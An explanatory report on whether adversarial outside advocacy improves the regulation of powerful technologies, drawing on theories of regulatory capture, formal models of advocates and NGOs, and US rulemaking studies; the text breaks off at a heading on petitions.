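# Does adversarial outside advocacy improve the regulation of powerful technologies?

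## What adversarial advocacy is and what would count as better regulation

Adversarial advocacy means trying to change a rule by openly opposing a company or a government agency, usually through lawsuits, protest, public criticism and electoral campaigns. Environmental and consumer groups have used these tactics for decades, and groups worried about AI have recently adopted them. Defenders argue that regulators otherwise hear mainly from the industries they oversee. Critics reply that the campaigns distort rules or turn technical questions into partisan fights.

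### Why industries organise and the public often does not

Suppose a lax pollution rule saves each of five firms $20 million a year and costs each of 50 million people $4. The public loses twice what the firms gain, yet each firm has good reason to hire a lobbyist, and hardly anyone will give up an afternoon to save $4. The economist Mancur Olson explained this collective action problem in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). Rational, self-interested members of a large group will not work for their common interest, even when they all agree on it, unless someone compels them or offers each a separate reward. Each member knows that one contribution will not noticeably affect whether the group gets the benefit.

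Small groups organise more easily than large ones, and most industries are small groups. Olson reported that 153 of 421 trade associations in the American metal products industry had fewer than 20 members. But business as a whole is a large group with the same trouble organising as any other, and in his account it had failed to stop progressive taxation and social-welfare laws. An industry has the greatest advantage on narrow questions that matter mostly to itself. This gives campaigners a reason to go public, because once the whole country is arguing about a question, the industry is no longer the only organised party.

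Six years later the economist George Stigler, in *The theory of economic regulation*, applied similar reasoning to regulators. He argued that industries generally acquire regulation and shape it for their own benefit. American quotas on imported oil cost consumers about $5 billion a year, though $2.5 billion in cash would have satisfied the industry equally well. Refiners preferred quotas because they would have had to share a cash subsidy with every new refinery. Voters who lose a little from such a policy have no reason to learn about it, but a politician who refuses ten large industries can expect all ten to work to elect a more obliging successor.

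Large groups do sometimes organise, which is an obvious difficulty for the theory. In *The Paradox of Group Size*, the sociologists Oliver and Marwell pointed out that Black Americans and women have built much larger movements in the United States than Armenian-Americans or paraplegics have. A bigger group contains more people with spare money or time, or strong convictions, and a demonstration needs only a certain number of them. So a large public can find advocates, although they may care more about the issue than the public they speak for.

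The political scientist James Q. Wilson turned these ideas into a typology, which Paul Quirk recalls in The Regulatory Review's *Jim Wilson* (2012). Wilson sorted policies by whether the benefits and the costs each fall on a few people or on many. A safety rule that burdens a few firms and protects millions belongs to what he called entrepreneurial politics, where somebody has to take up the cause of people who have not organised. Charles Cameron's teaching chapter *Assessing the Lay of the Land* keeps Wilson's four categories but sorts by which side has organised because, it argues, politics itself decides who gains and loses. By Cameron's count from a 2006 directory, corporations, trade associations and professional bodies made up about 52% of the 13,776 organised interests in Washington and public interest groups made up 4%, though these shares do not measure influence.

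### Regulatory capture

Many writers call the result regulatory capture, meaning a regulator's lasting tendency to favour the interests of the industry it regulates over those of the public. Carrigan and Coglianese note in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that Stigler never used the phrase in his article. The term has since become a stock explanation for almost any regulatory failure, and the legal scholar David Engstrom, in *Corralling Capture* (2013), asked for it to be used more rigorously.

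Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, set a demanding standard for proving capture. Anyone alleging it should offer an account of the public interest that argument or evidence could overturn, and show that policy moved away from it towards the industry. The accuser should also show that the industry intended the shift and acted effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of it. Showing that firms profit from a rule is not enough, since a rule that serves the public may also suit some firms. Showing motive is not enough either. Historians have often quoted an 1892 letter in which the lawyer Richard Olney advised a railroad president to keep the new Interstate Commerce Commission because it would come to take the railroads' view, but Olney's prediction is not evidence of what the commission did.

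Closer study has weakened at least one textbook case. In 1927 the Federal Radio Commission refused to widen the broadcast band, and later writers blamed incumbent stations that wanted to keep rivals out. In *Conclusion*, the closing chapter of the same book, Moss and Carpenter report essentially no evidence for this. Every major interest, including listeners and radio manufacturers, had supported the refusal.

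Carpenter and Moss also treat capture as a matter of degree. A rule is worth keeping if its benefits, minus its costs and the loss caused by industry influence, stay at or above some threshold, which may be zero. With benefits of 100, costs of 60 and a threshold of zero, a loss of 15 from industry influence leaves a net gain of 25. They call this weak capture. A loss of 50 leaves a net loss of 10, which is strong capture, and the public would do better with no rule or a new one. They suspect that weak capture is common and strong capture rare. If they are right, campaigners usually have something to gain by correcting an agency under industry influence, but also something to lose by destroying it.

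Capture can make rules stricter or laxer. Stigler worried about industries that use regulation to keep out competitors. Carpenter and Moss think firms now more often try to weaken rules and their enforcement, which they call corrosive capture. They add in a footnote that activists can also capture a regulator, if they value safety or the environment more highly than the public does. The same worry applies to tripartism, the proposal to give public interest groups a formal place beside the regulator and the industry.

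In The New Rambler's *What Is Regulatory Capture?*, Wallach objects that this definition is exceptionally demanding because the public interest is so hard to identify. Carpenter and Moss concede much of the point. Their closest thing to a proven case is the Civil Aeronautics Board, the former American airline regulator, and even there they call the proof of industry's role elusive. The objection also applies to the defence of adversarial advocacy. The claim that campaigners offset capture assumes that regulators favour industry by a certain amount, which hardly anyone has measured.

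### Adversarial is not the same as outside

Discussions of advocacy often conflate a group's stance with its route. Stance is whether the group opposes the company or agency or works with it. Route is how the group tries to influence decisions. Anke Tresch (2021), in *Outside Lobbying*, defines inside lobbying as direct interaction with policymakers, for example through advisory boards and consultations, and outside lobbying as indirect pressure through public opinion. This report also counts lawsuits and boycotts as outside advocacy, because courts and customers apply pressure from beyond the deciding institution.

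| Tactic | Route | Stance |
|---|---|---|
| Lawsuit against an agency | Outside, through a court | Adversarial |
| Street protest | Outside, through the press and voters | Adversarial |
| Consumer boycott | Outside, through a company's customers | Adversarial |
| Technical comment on a draft rule | Inside, through the agency's own consultation, though often in public view | Either: it may help to repair the draft or attack it |
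| Private memo to an official | Inside | Usually cooperative, unless it carries a threat |

Outside advocacy can also be cooperative, as when a group runs a joint publicity campaign with a company.

Organisations also do not divide neatly into insiders and outsiders. *Challenging the insider outsider approach to advocacy* (Wagner, Ocelík and colleagues, 2023) studied climate policy in Czechia, Finland, Ireland and Sweden and found that an organisation's type did not dictate its tactics. Greenpeace lobbied as well as demonstrated, and fossil fuel companies ran media campaigns. *Interest Group Strategies* (Binderkrantz, 2005) surveyed all national interest groups in Denmark and found that groups which used one kind of strategy more tended to use the other more too. Protest is the partial exception. Tresch's review of the literature finds it less common than media work, and more typical of groups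 with a broad cause than of business associations.

Comparing "groups that protest" with "groups that lobby" therefore usually means comparing groups that mix tactics. *Lobbying strategies and success*, a study of European Union legislation, found that neither route was inherently more successful and that the effect depended partly on what other tactics a group used.

### Two errors, and why stricter is not always better

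A regulator can make two kinds of error: approving a harmful product or activity, or blocking a beneficial one. People harmed by a wrongful approval may be identifiable and able to sue, but those denied a benefit often never learn what they missed. Better regulation here means regulation that reduces the total harm from both errors by more than any added expense of running and obeying the rules.

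An invented example shows that stricter regulation is not always better. An agency reviews 100 products, 10 of them harmful. Under a lenient rule, it approves 4 harmful products and blocks 5 beneficial ones. Under a strict rule, it approves 2 harmful products and blocks 40 beneficial ones. If each harmful approval costs society $50 million and each mistaken refusal costs $5 million, society loses $225 million under the lenient rule and $300 million under the strict one. If each harmful approval costs $100 million instead, the strict rule is better, with losses of $400 million compared with $425 million. The two rules do equally well when a harmful approval costs $87.5 million. Two people can therefore agree on how the agency performs under each rule and still disagree about which rule is better, because they disagree about how bad the harm would be. For a new technology, any estimate of that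 harm may be little more than a guess. An agency with better information might reduce both kinds of error at once, which a change in strictness alone can't be counted on to do.

Stigler gave a real example of a strict rule with a poor rationale. In the early 1930s, Texas and Louisiana limited trucks to a 7,000-pound payload if they served two or more railroad stations, and so competed with the railroads, but allowed 14,000 pounds if they served only one. Serving a second station does not make a truck more damaging to roads. The tighter limit protected railroads at shippers' expense. But truck limits in general were not only favours to railroads. Stigler found that, across the 48 states of the time, those with better road surfaces tended to allow heavier trucks, as one would expect if road damage were a genuine concern.

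Laxity can sometimes help, too. Since 1975 the US Federal Aviation Administration has promised not to punish airlines and their staff for most safety problems they report. Dorit Rubinstein Reiss (2012), in *The Benefits of Capture*, cites an estimate of some 900,000 reports, many containing information that the agency could not have obtained otherwise. Fatal accident rates fell steeply from the 1960s, but Reiss does not credit the programme with the fall, because too much else changed. To illustrate the danger of laxity, she describes how officials at the agency grew so close to Southwest Airlines that they let it fly problematic aircraft and warned it of coming inspections. Reiss argues that hostile relationships also have drawbacks, and that we need evidence to tell which arrangement works better in a given setting.

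### Four outcomes that studies measure

Researchers who ask whether advocacy "works" may be measuring any of four things:

- access, meaning whether officials meet a group, consult it or give it a seat on a committee;
- stringency, or how much a rule requires of those it binds;
- regulatory quality, or how well a rule stops harmful activities while letting beneficial ones proceed;
- durability, meaning whether the rule survives later courts, elections and industry pressure.

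An advocacy group can win a seat on an advisory board without changing anything, or win a strict rule that a court strikes down a year later. Access and stringency are fairly easy to measure, but estimating the quality of regulation requires figures for harms avoided and benefits lost, so researchers are tempted to use stringency as a proxy for quality.

A rule's survival is weak evidence that it is good, or that industry has captured the regulator. The economist W. Kip Viscusi noted that large textile firms stopped asking for changes to the American limits on cotton dust once they had complied with them, and he inferred that the cost of compliance now shielded them from new competitors. Carpenter and Moss answer that a rule may also last because the public likes it, or because American institutions make any law hard to change.

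Advocacy can also change the politics around a rule. One possible change is partisan polarization, a growing gap between the positions of rival parties' supporters or politicians, which is different from ordinary disagreement. If half of each party's voters favour a rule, the public is evenly split but the parties are not polarized. If 90% of one party's voters and 10% of the other's favour it, overall support is still one half (assuming parties of equal size), but what happens to the rule now depends on who wins the next election. A campaign could even raise support in both parties and still polarize them, say by moving one from 50% to 80% and the other from 50% to 55%, and a poll that reports only the national average would not show the gap.

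### Why causes are hard to establish

Comparing rules that drew a campaign with rules that did not can mislead about whether advocacy works, because campaigners choose which rules to campaign on. Ken Kollman's *Outside Lobbying* (1998), which draws on interviews with more than ninety interest group leaders and policymakers, argues that leaders appeal to the public largely to demonstrate support for their position. If they pick issues on which the public already agrees with them, their campaigns will look more effective than they are. Conversely, a group that protests only after officials have turned it away will have a poor record, even if its protests help. Without knowing how groups chose their issues, a researcher cannot tell which way this selection problem biases the results.

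Tactics also spread from group to group. Wagner and colleagues found that organisations tend to use the same strategies as their collaborators and as others who share their views. So if twenty allied groups all protest against one draft rule, that provides far fewer than twenty independent tests of whether protest works.

Industry also reacts, sometimes before anything becomes public. Stephane Wolton's *Lobbying, inside and out* presents a formal model in which both sides lobby privately over what a reform contains and publicly over whether it survives. In the model, private spending is associated with compromises that favour the status quo. A reform that passes without a public fight may therefore be one that industry has already weakened, while a loud fight may mean that industry tried to weaken the reform privately and failed. Tresch notes that researchers have paid too little attention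 to how rival groups respond to outside lobbying.

Disasters also make the effect of advocacy harder to isolate, because they prompt both campaigners and regulators to act. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill of 2010, the US Department of the Interior replaced the agency that had overseen offshore drilling, and France replaced its medicines regulator after the scandal over the drug Mediator. Sanford Gordon and Catherine Hafer found that public attention to mine safety and changes of political leadership together shaped enforcement in American mining, beyond what the industry's influence could explain. Protest and strict enforcement may well rise together in the months after an accident even if protest has no effect. To credit the protesters, a researcher would need to know what regulators did after similar accidents that drew no protest.

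## What formal models say about opposing advocates

Because real campaigns are hard to compare, some economists and legal scholars have used models to work out how opposing advocates would affect a decision if everyone pursued their own goals intelligently. A regulator can decide badly because it lacks information or because it favours the industry. Advocates can reduce its ignorance by finding evidence, and they can reduce its bias by making its favours worth less to the regulated firm.

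### Why two partisans may find more than one neutral investigator

An agency deciding how to regulate a pesticide could hire one neutral expert to look for evidence on both sides. *Advocates* (Dewatripont and Tirole, 1999) explains why this can fail, and *Sequential Advocacy* (Beniers, Dur and Swank, 2003) sets out the argument step by step. The agency can restrict the pesticide, permit wider use or keep the status quo. Evidence may exist for either change, and searching for it takes effort that the agency cannot monitor. The agency can recognise good evidence, but a court could not verify it, so the expert's contract can tie pay only to the final decision. If evidence turns up for only one change, the agency makes that change. If it turns up for both or neither, the agency keeps the status quo.

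Suppose the agency pays its expert a bonus only when policy changes, since a bonus for the status quo would reward doing nothing. Once the expert has evidence for restriction, finding evidence for wider use can only reduce the expert's pay. The two findings would cancel out, policy would stay the same, and the expert would earn no more than someone who had found nothing.

Some invented figures show how expensive this is. Each search costs the expert $1,000 in effort and has a 40% chance of success. Searching one side gives a 40% chance of a bonus. Searching both gives 48%, because the agency pays the bonus only if exactly one search succeeds. The second search adds only eight percentage points, so the bonus must reach $12,500 to cover its cost. The agency then pays an average of $6,000 for $2,000 of work. If each search succeeded half the time or more, no bonus would be large enough to make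 the expert search both sides.

Now suppose the agency hires two advocates and pays each one only if the decision goes that advocate's way. Each wins when their own search succeeds and their rival's fails, which happens 24% of the time. A bonus of about $4,170 covers each advocate's effort, so the agency expects to pay $2,000 in all and gets the same evidence for a third of the price. *The Internal Organization of Government* (Tirole 1993), an earlier lecture, used the idea to explain why governments have ministries with clashing missions rather than ministries that all pursue the general good.

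In the model, the decision maker sets the advocates' pay, and the advocates cannot forge or hide evidence. Campaign groups, by contrast, get their money from donors, who may well reward victories but might reward publicity as readily as research.

The order in which advocates search also matters. When both search at once, an early discovery by one discourages the other, who can now hope for the status quo at best. Beniers and colleagues show that the agency must then pay extra to keep the second advocate working. It can avoid this by letting one side finish before the other begins, as when a finance ministry reviews a budget that a spending ministry has drawn up. But the decision then takes longer or rests on less evidence. *Efficient Communication in Organizations* (2022) also supports taking turns, in a model where people can lie but bigger lies hurt the liar more. Consulting opposed parties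 publicly and one after another was the only simple procedure that was both efficient and collusion-proof.

### When rivals reveal what they know

Advocates who hold evidence may withhold some of it. In *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, Milgrom and Roberts (1986) asked when a decision maker can still learn everything from parties who may conceal facts but cannot falsify them. A shrewd official may need only one such party. Suppose a manufacturer has measured its product's accident rate and can prove the figure. If the official treats silence as a sign of the worst possible rate, any manufacturer with a better figure will disclose it, so the official can infer the rate even when the manufacturer stays silent.

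This works only if the official knows what the firm has measured and what it would like to hide. Milgrom and Roberts found that when officials know less, competition between parties is not generally sufficient, though it can be if the parties' interests are opposed enough. The underlying condition, as Gentzkow and Kamenica state it, is that whatever the truth is, someone who knows it must want it known.

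A campaign group without a laboratory cannot meet that condition, however hostile it is to the industry. In the pesticide example, the manufacturer's side finds evidence for wider use 40% of the time. In two-fifths of those cases, a rival would have found opposing evidence and kept the status quo. If only the manufacturer's side can afford to search, nobody finds that evidence. An official could allow for the missing search, but would have to guess what it might have found. By this reasoning, paying for a critic's toxicologists could improve a decision more than paying for its protests.

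Even groups with money for research may investigate less when they have a rival. Lefebvre and Martimort (2026), in *A Demand-Side Driven Explanation of Niche Lobbying*, modelled groups that choose in private how hard to investigate. Suppose an official thinks a safeguard has a 50% chance of being worthwhile, and expects a campaign group to find proof 60% of the time if proof exists. If only that group is looking and it reports nothing, the official's confidence drops to about 29%. If an industry group is looking equally hard for proof of the opposite and both report nothing, confidence stays at 50%. Reporting nothing therefore hurts the campaigners' case less when they have a rival, so they have less reason to investigate. Lefebvre and Martimort conclude that groups work harder when they specialise in different questions. They also cite work by Kartik, Lee and Wu in which adding experts can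 leave the decision maker worse off.

This result differs from Dewatripont and Tirole's because the advocates' incentives differ. In Dewatripont and Tirole's model, the agency can raise the bonus until both advocates search for information. In Lefebvre and Martimort's model, the official pays nobody, and the groups search only to influence what the official believes. Outside campaigners are more like these groups, so the case for two opposed investigators is weaker for them than for advocates an agency hires.

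### Tripartism

In the models so far, the official wants the right answer. *Tripartism* (Ayres and Braithwaite 1991) deals with an official who may come to favour the firm. It builds on a game by the political scientist John Scholz, in which a firm either honours the spirit of a rule or evades it, and an agency is either flexible or punitive. Both do better when they cooperate than when they are hostile to each other, but each would do best by exploiting the other's good faith. If they expect to deal with each other for years, each can cooperate as long as the other does and retaliate if it stops, and the threat of retaliation keeps both cooperating.

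Long acquaintance also gives the firm time to win over or corrupt the officials. The standard precautions are to rotate staff, limit their discretion, or have one agency cover several industries. Ayres and Braithwaite point out that all three make cooperation harder to build.

In formal models, a little regulatory capture can be good. Suppose the agency and the firm each score 4 points for exploiting a cooperative partner, 3 for mutual cooperation, 2 for mutual hostility and 0 for being exploited. A partly captured agency gives some weight to the firm's score and the rest to its own. Once the firm's share of the weight passes a quarter, the agency no longer gains by harassing a firm that complies. Until that share passes a half, the agency still prefers to punish a firm that evades. Between a quarter and a half, the two sides can therefore settle into cooperation, where each scores 3 instead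 of 2. Above a half, the agency is lenient whatever the firm does, so the firm evades.

Tripartism is meant to prevent harmful capture while preserving cooperation between the regulator and the firm. A public interest group receives all the information the regulator has, a seat in the negotiations and the same legal power as the regulator to proceed against the firm. If the regulator ignores an evasion, the group can punish the firm, so the firm gains little by winning the regulator over. The group works inside the process, but it protects the public because it can turn adversarial. Private enforcement of this sort has a long history. English law relied heavily on private prosecutions in the 14th and 15th centuries, and the US Congress revived the idea in the False Claims Act, under which private parties have brought many cases against defence contractors.

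The firm might also capture the group. Ayres and Braithwaite propose keeping the position contestable, so that other groups can watch the group that holds it and step in. Their example is the Australian Federation of Consumer Organizations, where one of them worked in the early 1980s. The federation could staff only about 50 committees on product standards at a time. For some others, it asked to see drafts and minutes, and it trusted the standards body to warn it of anything important, because that body knew the federation would probably find out later and make trouble.

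An extreme group would cause the opposite problem. In the game above, a firm scores 0 if it complies and the group punishes it anyway, but 2 if it evades, so a group that punishes everyone removes the reason to comply. Much therefore depends on who chooses the group. Ayres and Braithwaite discuss letting political parties put their choices in election platforms, or giving citizens vouchers to assign to the groups they prefer. Both methods would select for popularity, which doesn't guarantee technical judgement or restraint. Ayres and Braithwaite call their case for tripartism "purely theoretical" and ask others to find out where it holds.

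### A biased regulator and an outside NGO

*A Theory of NGO Activism* (Daubanes and Rochet, 2016) models an NGO (non-governmental organisation) that has no formal role in the regulator's decision but can threaten a firm directly, for example with a boycott, after the regulator has approved the firm's project.

Each unit of the project is worth v to the firm and imposes a cost c on everyone else. The project is good if c is low, below v, and bad if c is high, above v. Before anyone knows which it is, the firm can spend money on lobbying. The regulator then learns whether the project is good or bad, but lobbying makes it count each dollar of profit as 1 + α dollars, where α is the firm's lobbying expenditure divided by i, the price of influence. The regulator approves a bad project if (1 + α)v is at least c.

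Suppose a project of size 1 has v = 1 and an external cost of 0.2 with probability 0.7 or 1.5 with probability 0.3, and the price of influence is 0.4. An unbiased regulator approves only good projects, for an expected net benefit of 0.7 × (1 − 0.2) = 0.56. Getting bad projects approved requires a bias of 0.5, which costs the firm 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2. The extra approvals bring it an expected profit of 0.3, so it lobbies. Society then loses 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15 on bad projects and 0.2 in wasted lobbying, so the expected net benefit falls to 0.21.

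More than half of that loss is money spent on lobbying. Daubanes and Rochet assume that lobbying sways regulators without informing them, reasoning that governments appoint regulators for their expertise. If lobbyists also supplied useful facts, capture would do less harm and the NGO would have less to correct.

Raising the price of influence helps only if the increase is large enough. At a price of 0.5, the firm would still lobby but would spend 0.25, and the net benefit would fall further, to 0.16. Lobbying stops only when the price passes 0.6. Daubanes and Rochet think this may explain why American banks lobbied more after the 2010 Dodd-Frank financial reforms.

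The NGO sees only a noisy signal of the external cost, and the noise, σ, is greater in secretive or complicated industries. The NGO can mobilize against an approved project with intensity m, at a cost of γm, and the campaign would then do the firm a random amount of harm between zero and m. If damage to the firm's reputation lasts, the firm backs down as soon as m reaches 2v, because the average harm then equals its profit, v. If reputations recover faster, the NGO needs a bigger threat, up to 4.25v in the range that the model covers. Within that range, firms always give in and no boycott takes place. If the model is right, the boycotts reported in newspapers are unusual cases and a poor sample of what activists achieve.

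The last parameter, β, measures how radical the NGO is. An NGO with β = 0 weighs profit as society does, and one with β = 1 ignores it. If reputational damage is lasting, the NGO opposes a project when it expects the external cost to be at least (1 + 2γ − β)v. An NGO that is more radical or can mobilize more cheaply therefore acts on weaker evidence.

If γ is 0.1, each mobilization costs 0.2. If the NGO would stop one bad project in three, the firm's expected gain from lobbying drops from 0.3 to 0.2, which equals the cost of lobbying. If the NGO would stop more than that, the firm would lose by lobbying, so it doesn't lobby. The regulator then stays unbiased and approves only good projects. The NGO can see that there was no lobbying, so it knows the approved projects are good and doesn't protest them. The net benefit returns to 0.56.

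The table shows results for several NGOs, assuming normally distributed noise in their signals. The two middle columns give the shares of bad and good projects that each NGO would stop if the regulator approved everything.

| Case | Bad projects stopped | Good projects stopped | Does the firm lobby? | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator immune to lobbying, no NGO | None | None | No | 0.56 |
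| Regulator open to lobbying, no NGO | None | None | Yes | 0.21 |
| NGO with β = 0 and a fair signal (σ = 0.83) | 30% | 2% | Yes | 0.22 |
| NGO with β = 0.4 and the same signal | 63% | 11% | No | 0.56 |
| NGO with β = 0.4 and a poor signal (σ = 1.7) | 30% | 10% | Yes | 0.17 |
| NGO that opposes everything | 100% | 100% | No | −0.14 |

When the signal is fairly accurate, the more radical NGO does much more good than the one that shares society's values. Its willingness to act on weaker evidence deters the firm from lobbying, so the NGO never has occasion to attack a good project by mistake. The more radical NGO does harm when the signal is poor, because it stops too few bad projects to deter lobbying and the loss from the good projects it blocks outweighs the benefit of stopping bad ones.

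An NGO that opposes everything also ends the lobbying, but only because it makes approval worthless. It spends 0.2 fighting each good project, or 0.14 on average. If firms stopped proposing projects, the net benefit would be zero. Daubanes and Rochet assume there are no such NGOs in their main analysis, so this last row comes from their welfare formula, not from one of their propositions.

The other rows fit those propositions. An NGO that deters lobbying always improves welfare. If lobbying continues, the NGO can still help, provided that its information is good enough and mobilizing costs less than the 0.5 that society saves here when a bad project is stopped. An NGO with β = 0 cannot lower welfare, because it acts only when the expected saving to society exceeds the cost of acting.

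In the published version, *The Rise of NGO Activism* (Daubanes and Rochet, 2019), the NGO ignores the firm's profit altogether, which leaves it less room to do good. With the example's other numbers, such an NGO would oppose projects it knew nothing about unless a mobilization cost more than 0.59. But while lobbying continues, its opposition can improve matters only if a mobilization costs less than 0.5. No cost meets both conditions, so this NGO can help only by deterring lobbying.

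There is a little evidence that deterrence happens. Across nine American industrial sectors from 2002 to 2014, Daubanes and Rochet found that 50 more critical NGO reports in one year were associated with $32 million less lobbying by the sector the next year. An earlier estimate, which did not control for changes affecting all sectors in the same year, was $65 million. Daubanes and Rochet call the relationship only suggestive, and it could have other causes.

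### Brent Spar

*Activists versus Captured Regulators* (Daubanes and Rochet, 2013) describes the best-known case of activists acting on bad information, that of the Brent Spar, an oil platform Shell wanted to dispose of in 1995. Shell estimated that 50 tonnes of oil remained on board, several outside studies supported the figure, and the British government approved Shell's plan. Greenpeace activists occupied the platform illegally and estimated 5,500 tonnes from too few samples. Greenpeace called for a boycott, which spread widely, and Shell adopted the activists' preferred disposal method. Later audits put the oil at between 75 and 100 tonnes.

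Shell's figure for the quantity of oil was somewhat low, and Greenpeace's was at least 55 times too high. Daubanes and Rochet judge that the method Shell finally used was worse than the one the government had approved. That judgment also depends on how much it matters to keep industrial waste out of the sea, which people may disagree about. But Greenpeace's error did not make the boycott less effective, because Shell gave in over the damage it expected from the boycott, and a false claim can do as much damage as a true one if the public believes it.

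Daubanes and Rochet also consider the reverse case, in which Shell's plan was the harmful one and Greenpeace's estimate was correct. Even a captured regulator might have ordered the better method from the start to avoid a boycott. The public would then have seen no conflict and given the activists no credit.

The case also shows a weakness in the model. The model's NGO knows whether lobbying has swayed the regulator, and it never opposes a project that an unbiased regulator has approved. Real activists have to guess whether the regulator has been swayed. If they assume capture whenever a regulator sides with a company, they will attack honest regulators' sound approvals as well as corrupt ones.

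### Where the models favour adversaries and what they omit

In these models, adversaries do best when the disputed facts can be checked, critics have the resources to check them, and firms expect critics to act on what they find. Adversarial advocacy is therefore more promising in a dispute over emissions that anyone can measure at the factory fence than in one over a secret process whose dangers may take decades to appear. In the second kind of dispute, giving outsiders access to company records may help more than a larger campaign budget.

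All of this assumes that the critics care about the harm. Fioretti, Saint-Jean and Smith (2024), in *NGO Activism*, note that researchers disagree about whether NGOs are principled advocates or instruments of strategic capture, partly because NGOs rarely disclose how they make decisions. They argue that NGOs respond to the incentives their stakeholders give them. A group that needs conflict to raise money might keep fighting after the evidence no longer supports its position, which is much like having a high β.

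In Daubanes and Rochet's model, the firm can lobby or give in, but it cannot fight back against the NGO. In the example, a firm deterred from lobbying would gain 0.1 if it could neutralise the NGO completely, so it would be willing to spend up to 0.1 on discrediting the group, suing it or making the firm's own operations harder to inspect. If the firm succeeded, society would lose the 0.35 that the NGO had protected, plus whatever the firm had spent. The NGO might then spend more in response, and escalating spending by both sides could use up much of the benefit at stake.

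None of the models includes competing parties or elections. Daubanes and Rochet say that studying lawmakers would require a slightly different model, but it may have to differ more than that. In their model, only lobbying can bias the regulator. In practice, elected politicians appoint many regulators and can rewrite the laws that those regulators enforce. A campaign might stop a harmful project this year but also persuade one party's voters that the rule behind the decision is the other party's policy. The models would include the gain from stopping the project but not the loss if the rule were repealed after the next election.

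## Statistical studies of who influences rules

The formal models do not settle how much industries sway regulators in practice. The United States is a good place to study this because its federal agencies write much of the country's binding law and keep a written record of the process. Under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, an agency generally publishes a proposed rule, takes written comments from anyone, and then publishes a final rule. Researchers can compare the two versions with the comments and count how often each side got what it asked for. This success rate is an imperfect measure of influence, because a group also succeeds when it asks for what the agency was going to do anyway.

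### Comments from business and from everyone else

*A Bias Towards Business?* (Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee, 2006) analysed almost 1,700 comments on more than 30 rules from 1994 to 2001. Only business commenters influenced the content of the final rules, and they had more influence when they submitted a larger share of the comments.

*Policy Influence*, by Judge-Lord, studied more contentious rules and found no such advantage for businesses. The sample included 31 proposed rules that had drawn a mass comment campaign and 45 that had not but had drawn comments from the same organisations. Research assistants read the comments, and Judge-Lord grouped organisations that lobbied together into coalitions. Each coalition received a score from −2, if the rule moved the opposite way from its request, to 2, if it got most of what it asked for. Coalitions made up mainly of businesses scored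 about 0.2 points lower than others, well within the margin of error.

Agreeing with the agency did predict success. Coalitions that supported the proposed rule scored about 1.5 points higher than those that opposed it. This is partly a result of how success was measured, since agencies often finalise a rule without changing it, and supporters then count as winners. Judge-Lord also left out proposals that agencies withdrew, so the opponents' biggest victories are missing. Larger coalitions also did better. The political scientist Maraam Dwidar, whom the Niskanen Center interviewed for *How Bureaucrats Make Good Policy*, finds that agencies respond especially to coalitions that bring together different kinds of organisation.

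The two results on business are compatible if industry's advantage is greatest where few others take part, as Olson's account of narrow questions would suggest. But the studies also cover different years and measure success differently, so publicity may not fully explain why their results differ.

Some non-business commenters who seem to support a company independently may have financial ties to it. When nonprofits that recently received a company's grants comment on a rule, the agency's discussion of the final rule resembles the company's own comments more closely.

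### Before the public sees a draft

An agency may have settled most of the important questions by the time it asks for comments. In *Rulemaking in the Shade*, Wagner, Barnes and Peters (2011) studied a complete set of complex US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) rules on toxic air pollution from industry. They traced who took part from before each proposal until after the final rule. The law requires little record of contacts at either end of this process, and they argue that imbalances in participation at these stages affected the content of the rules. Even the open comment period can exclude people in practice, if a rule is so long and technical that only a well-staffed organisation can respond.

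Susan Webb Yackee, in *The Politics of Ex Parte Lobbying*, examined private conversations between lobbyists and officials before a rule is proposed. The study covered 133 interested parties and 19 rules at seven transport agencies, using government documents and a telephone survey of the parties. These conversations were associated with changes in the rules' content, even after controlling for more public ways of taking part. The study also found suggestive evidence that the conversations helped get some rules withdrawn.

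Officials have an honest reason to take such calls, because they need to know what is technically feasible and the regulated firms often have the data. All 19 rules began with an advance notice, in which the agency announces that it may regulate and asks questions. Outsiders therefore had more warning than usual, and private contacts might matter more for rules without an advance notice.

Early contacts can make comparisons of proposed and final rules misleading. Suppose an air agency wants to cut emissions by 50%, proposes 60% because it expects industry to complain, and settles for 50%. A water agency wants a 60% cut, but after private talks with industry it proposes 50% and adopts that unchanged. A researcher who compared the proposed and final rules would record an industry victory only at the air agency, which is the reverse of what happened. Wagner, Barnes and Peters consider whether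 the EPA, like the air agency in this example, issued very strict early proposals because it anticipated industry pressure.

### Lobbying the White House review office

Most agencies must also send their important rules to the president's Office of Management and Budget, which can ask for changes before publication. Interest groups may request meetings with the office during its review. The office has had to log these meetings since 1993, after critics complained that business groups were using them to influence rules in secret.

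*Influence and the Administrative Process* (Haeder and Yackee, 2015) examined 1,526 final rules that the US Office of Management and Budget reviewed between January 2005 and June 2011. Groups lobbied the office on 126 of them. The study used plagiarism-detection software to compare the text that agencies submitted with the text they published. For the lobbied rules it analysed, the median change was 11%. Each additional group that lobbied was associated with 0.6 percentage points more change, and each professional lobbying firm with 1.9 points more.

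They also estimated what happened when only one side attended a meeting. The ranges in the table follow from their published standard errors.

| Who attended | Extra change in the text per meeting | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Industry groups only | 2.3 points | 0.6 to 4.0 |
| Public interest groups only | 5.0 points | −1.4 to 11.4 |

Haeder and Yackee conclude that unopposed lobbying by industry is associated with more change to rules, but that unopposed lobbying by public interest groups is not. The first finding is well supported. The estimate for public interest groups, however, is larger than the one for industry and much less precise, so it is compatible with their meetings having no effect or several times the effect of industry's. Rules on which only one type of group lobbied also did not change significantly more than rules on which both did. The study therefore gives only indirect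 support to the idea that the presence of critics reduces industry's influence.

It also measures how much a rule changed, but not whether the rule became stricter or weaker. One change was to a Food and Drug Administration rule on medicines that use ozone-depleting substances. An organisation lobbied for more time for a widely used asthma drug, and the final rule gave the drug another year. No public interest group had lobbied. The delay made the rule less strict, but whether it made the rule worse depends on how hard it would have been for patients to switch drugs and how much another year of use damaged the ozone layer.

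Advocates of stronger regulation have read more into the results. The Center for Progressive Reform's *New Research Affirms That Corporate Interest Lobbying at OIRA Holds Sway* presents the study as further evidence that the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), the part of the budget office that carries out the reviews, is fundamentally deregulatory. The Center's own 2011 count found that 65% of participants in the meetings represented regulated industries and 12% represented public interest groups, and that rules discussed at meetings were 29% more likely to change. But a badly drafted or controversial rule could both attract lobbyists and be more likely to change, even if the lobbying had no effect. Haeder and Yackee controlled for a rule's length and economic significance, among other things, and still describe their result as an association that may not be causal. This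 is one reason some researchers have turned to randomised experiments.

### Petitions and public access

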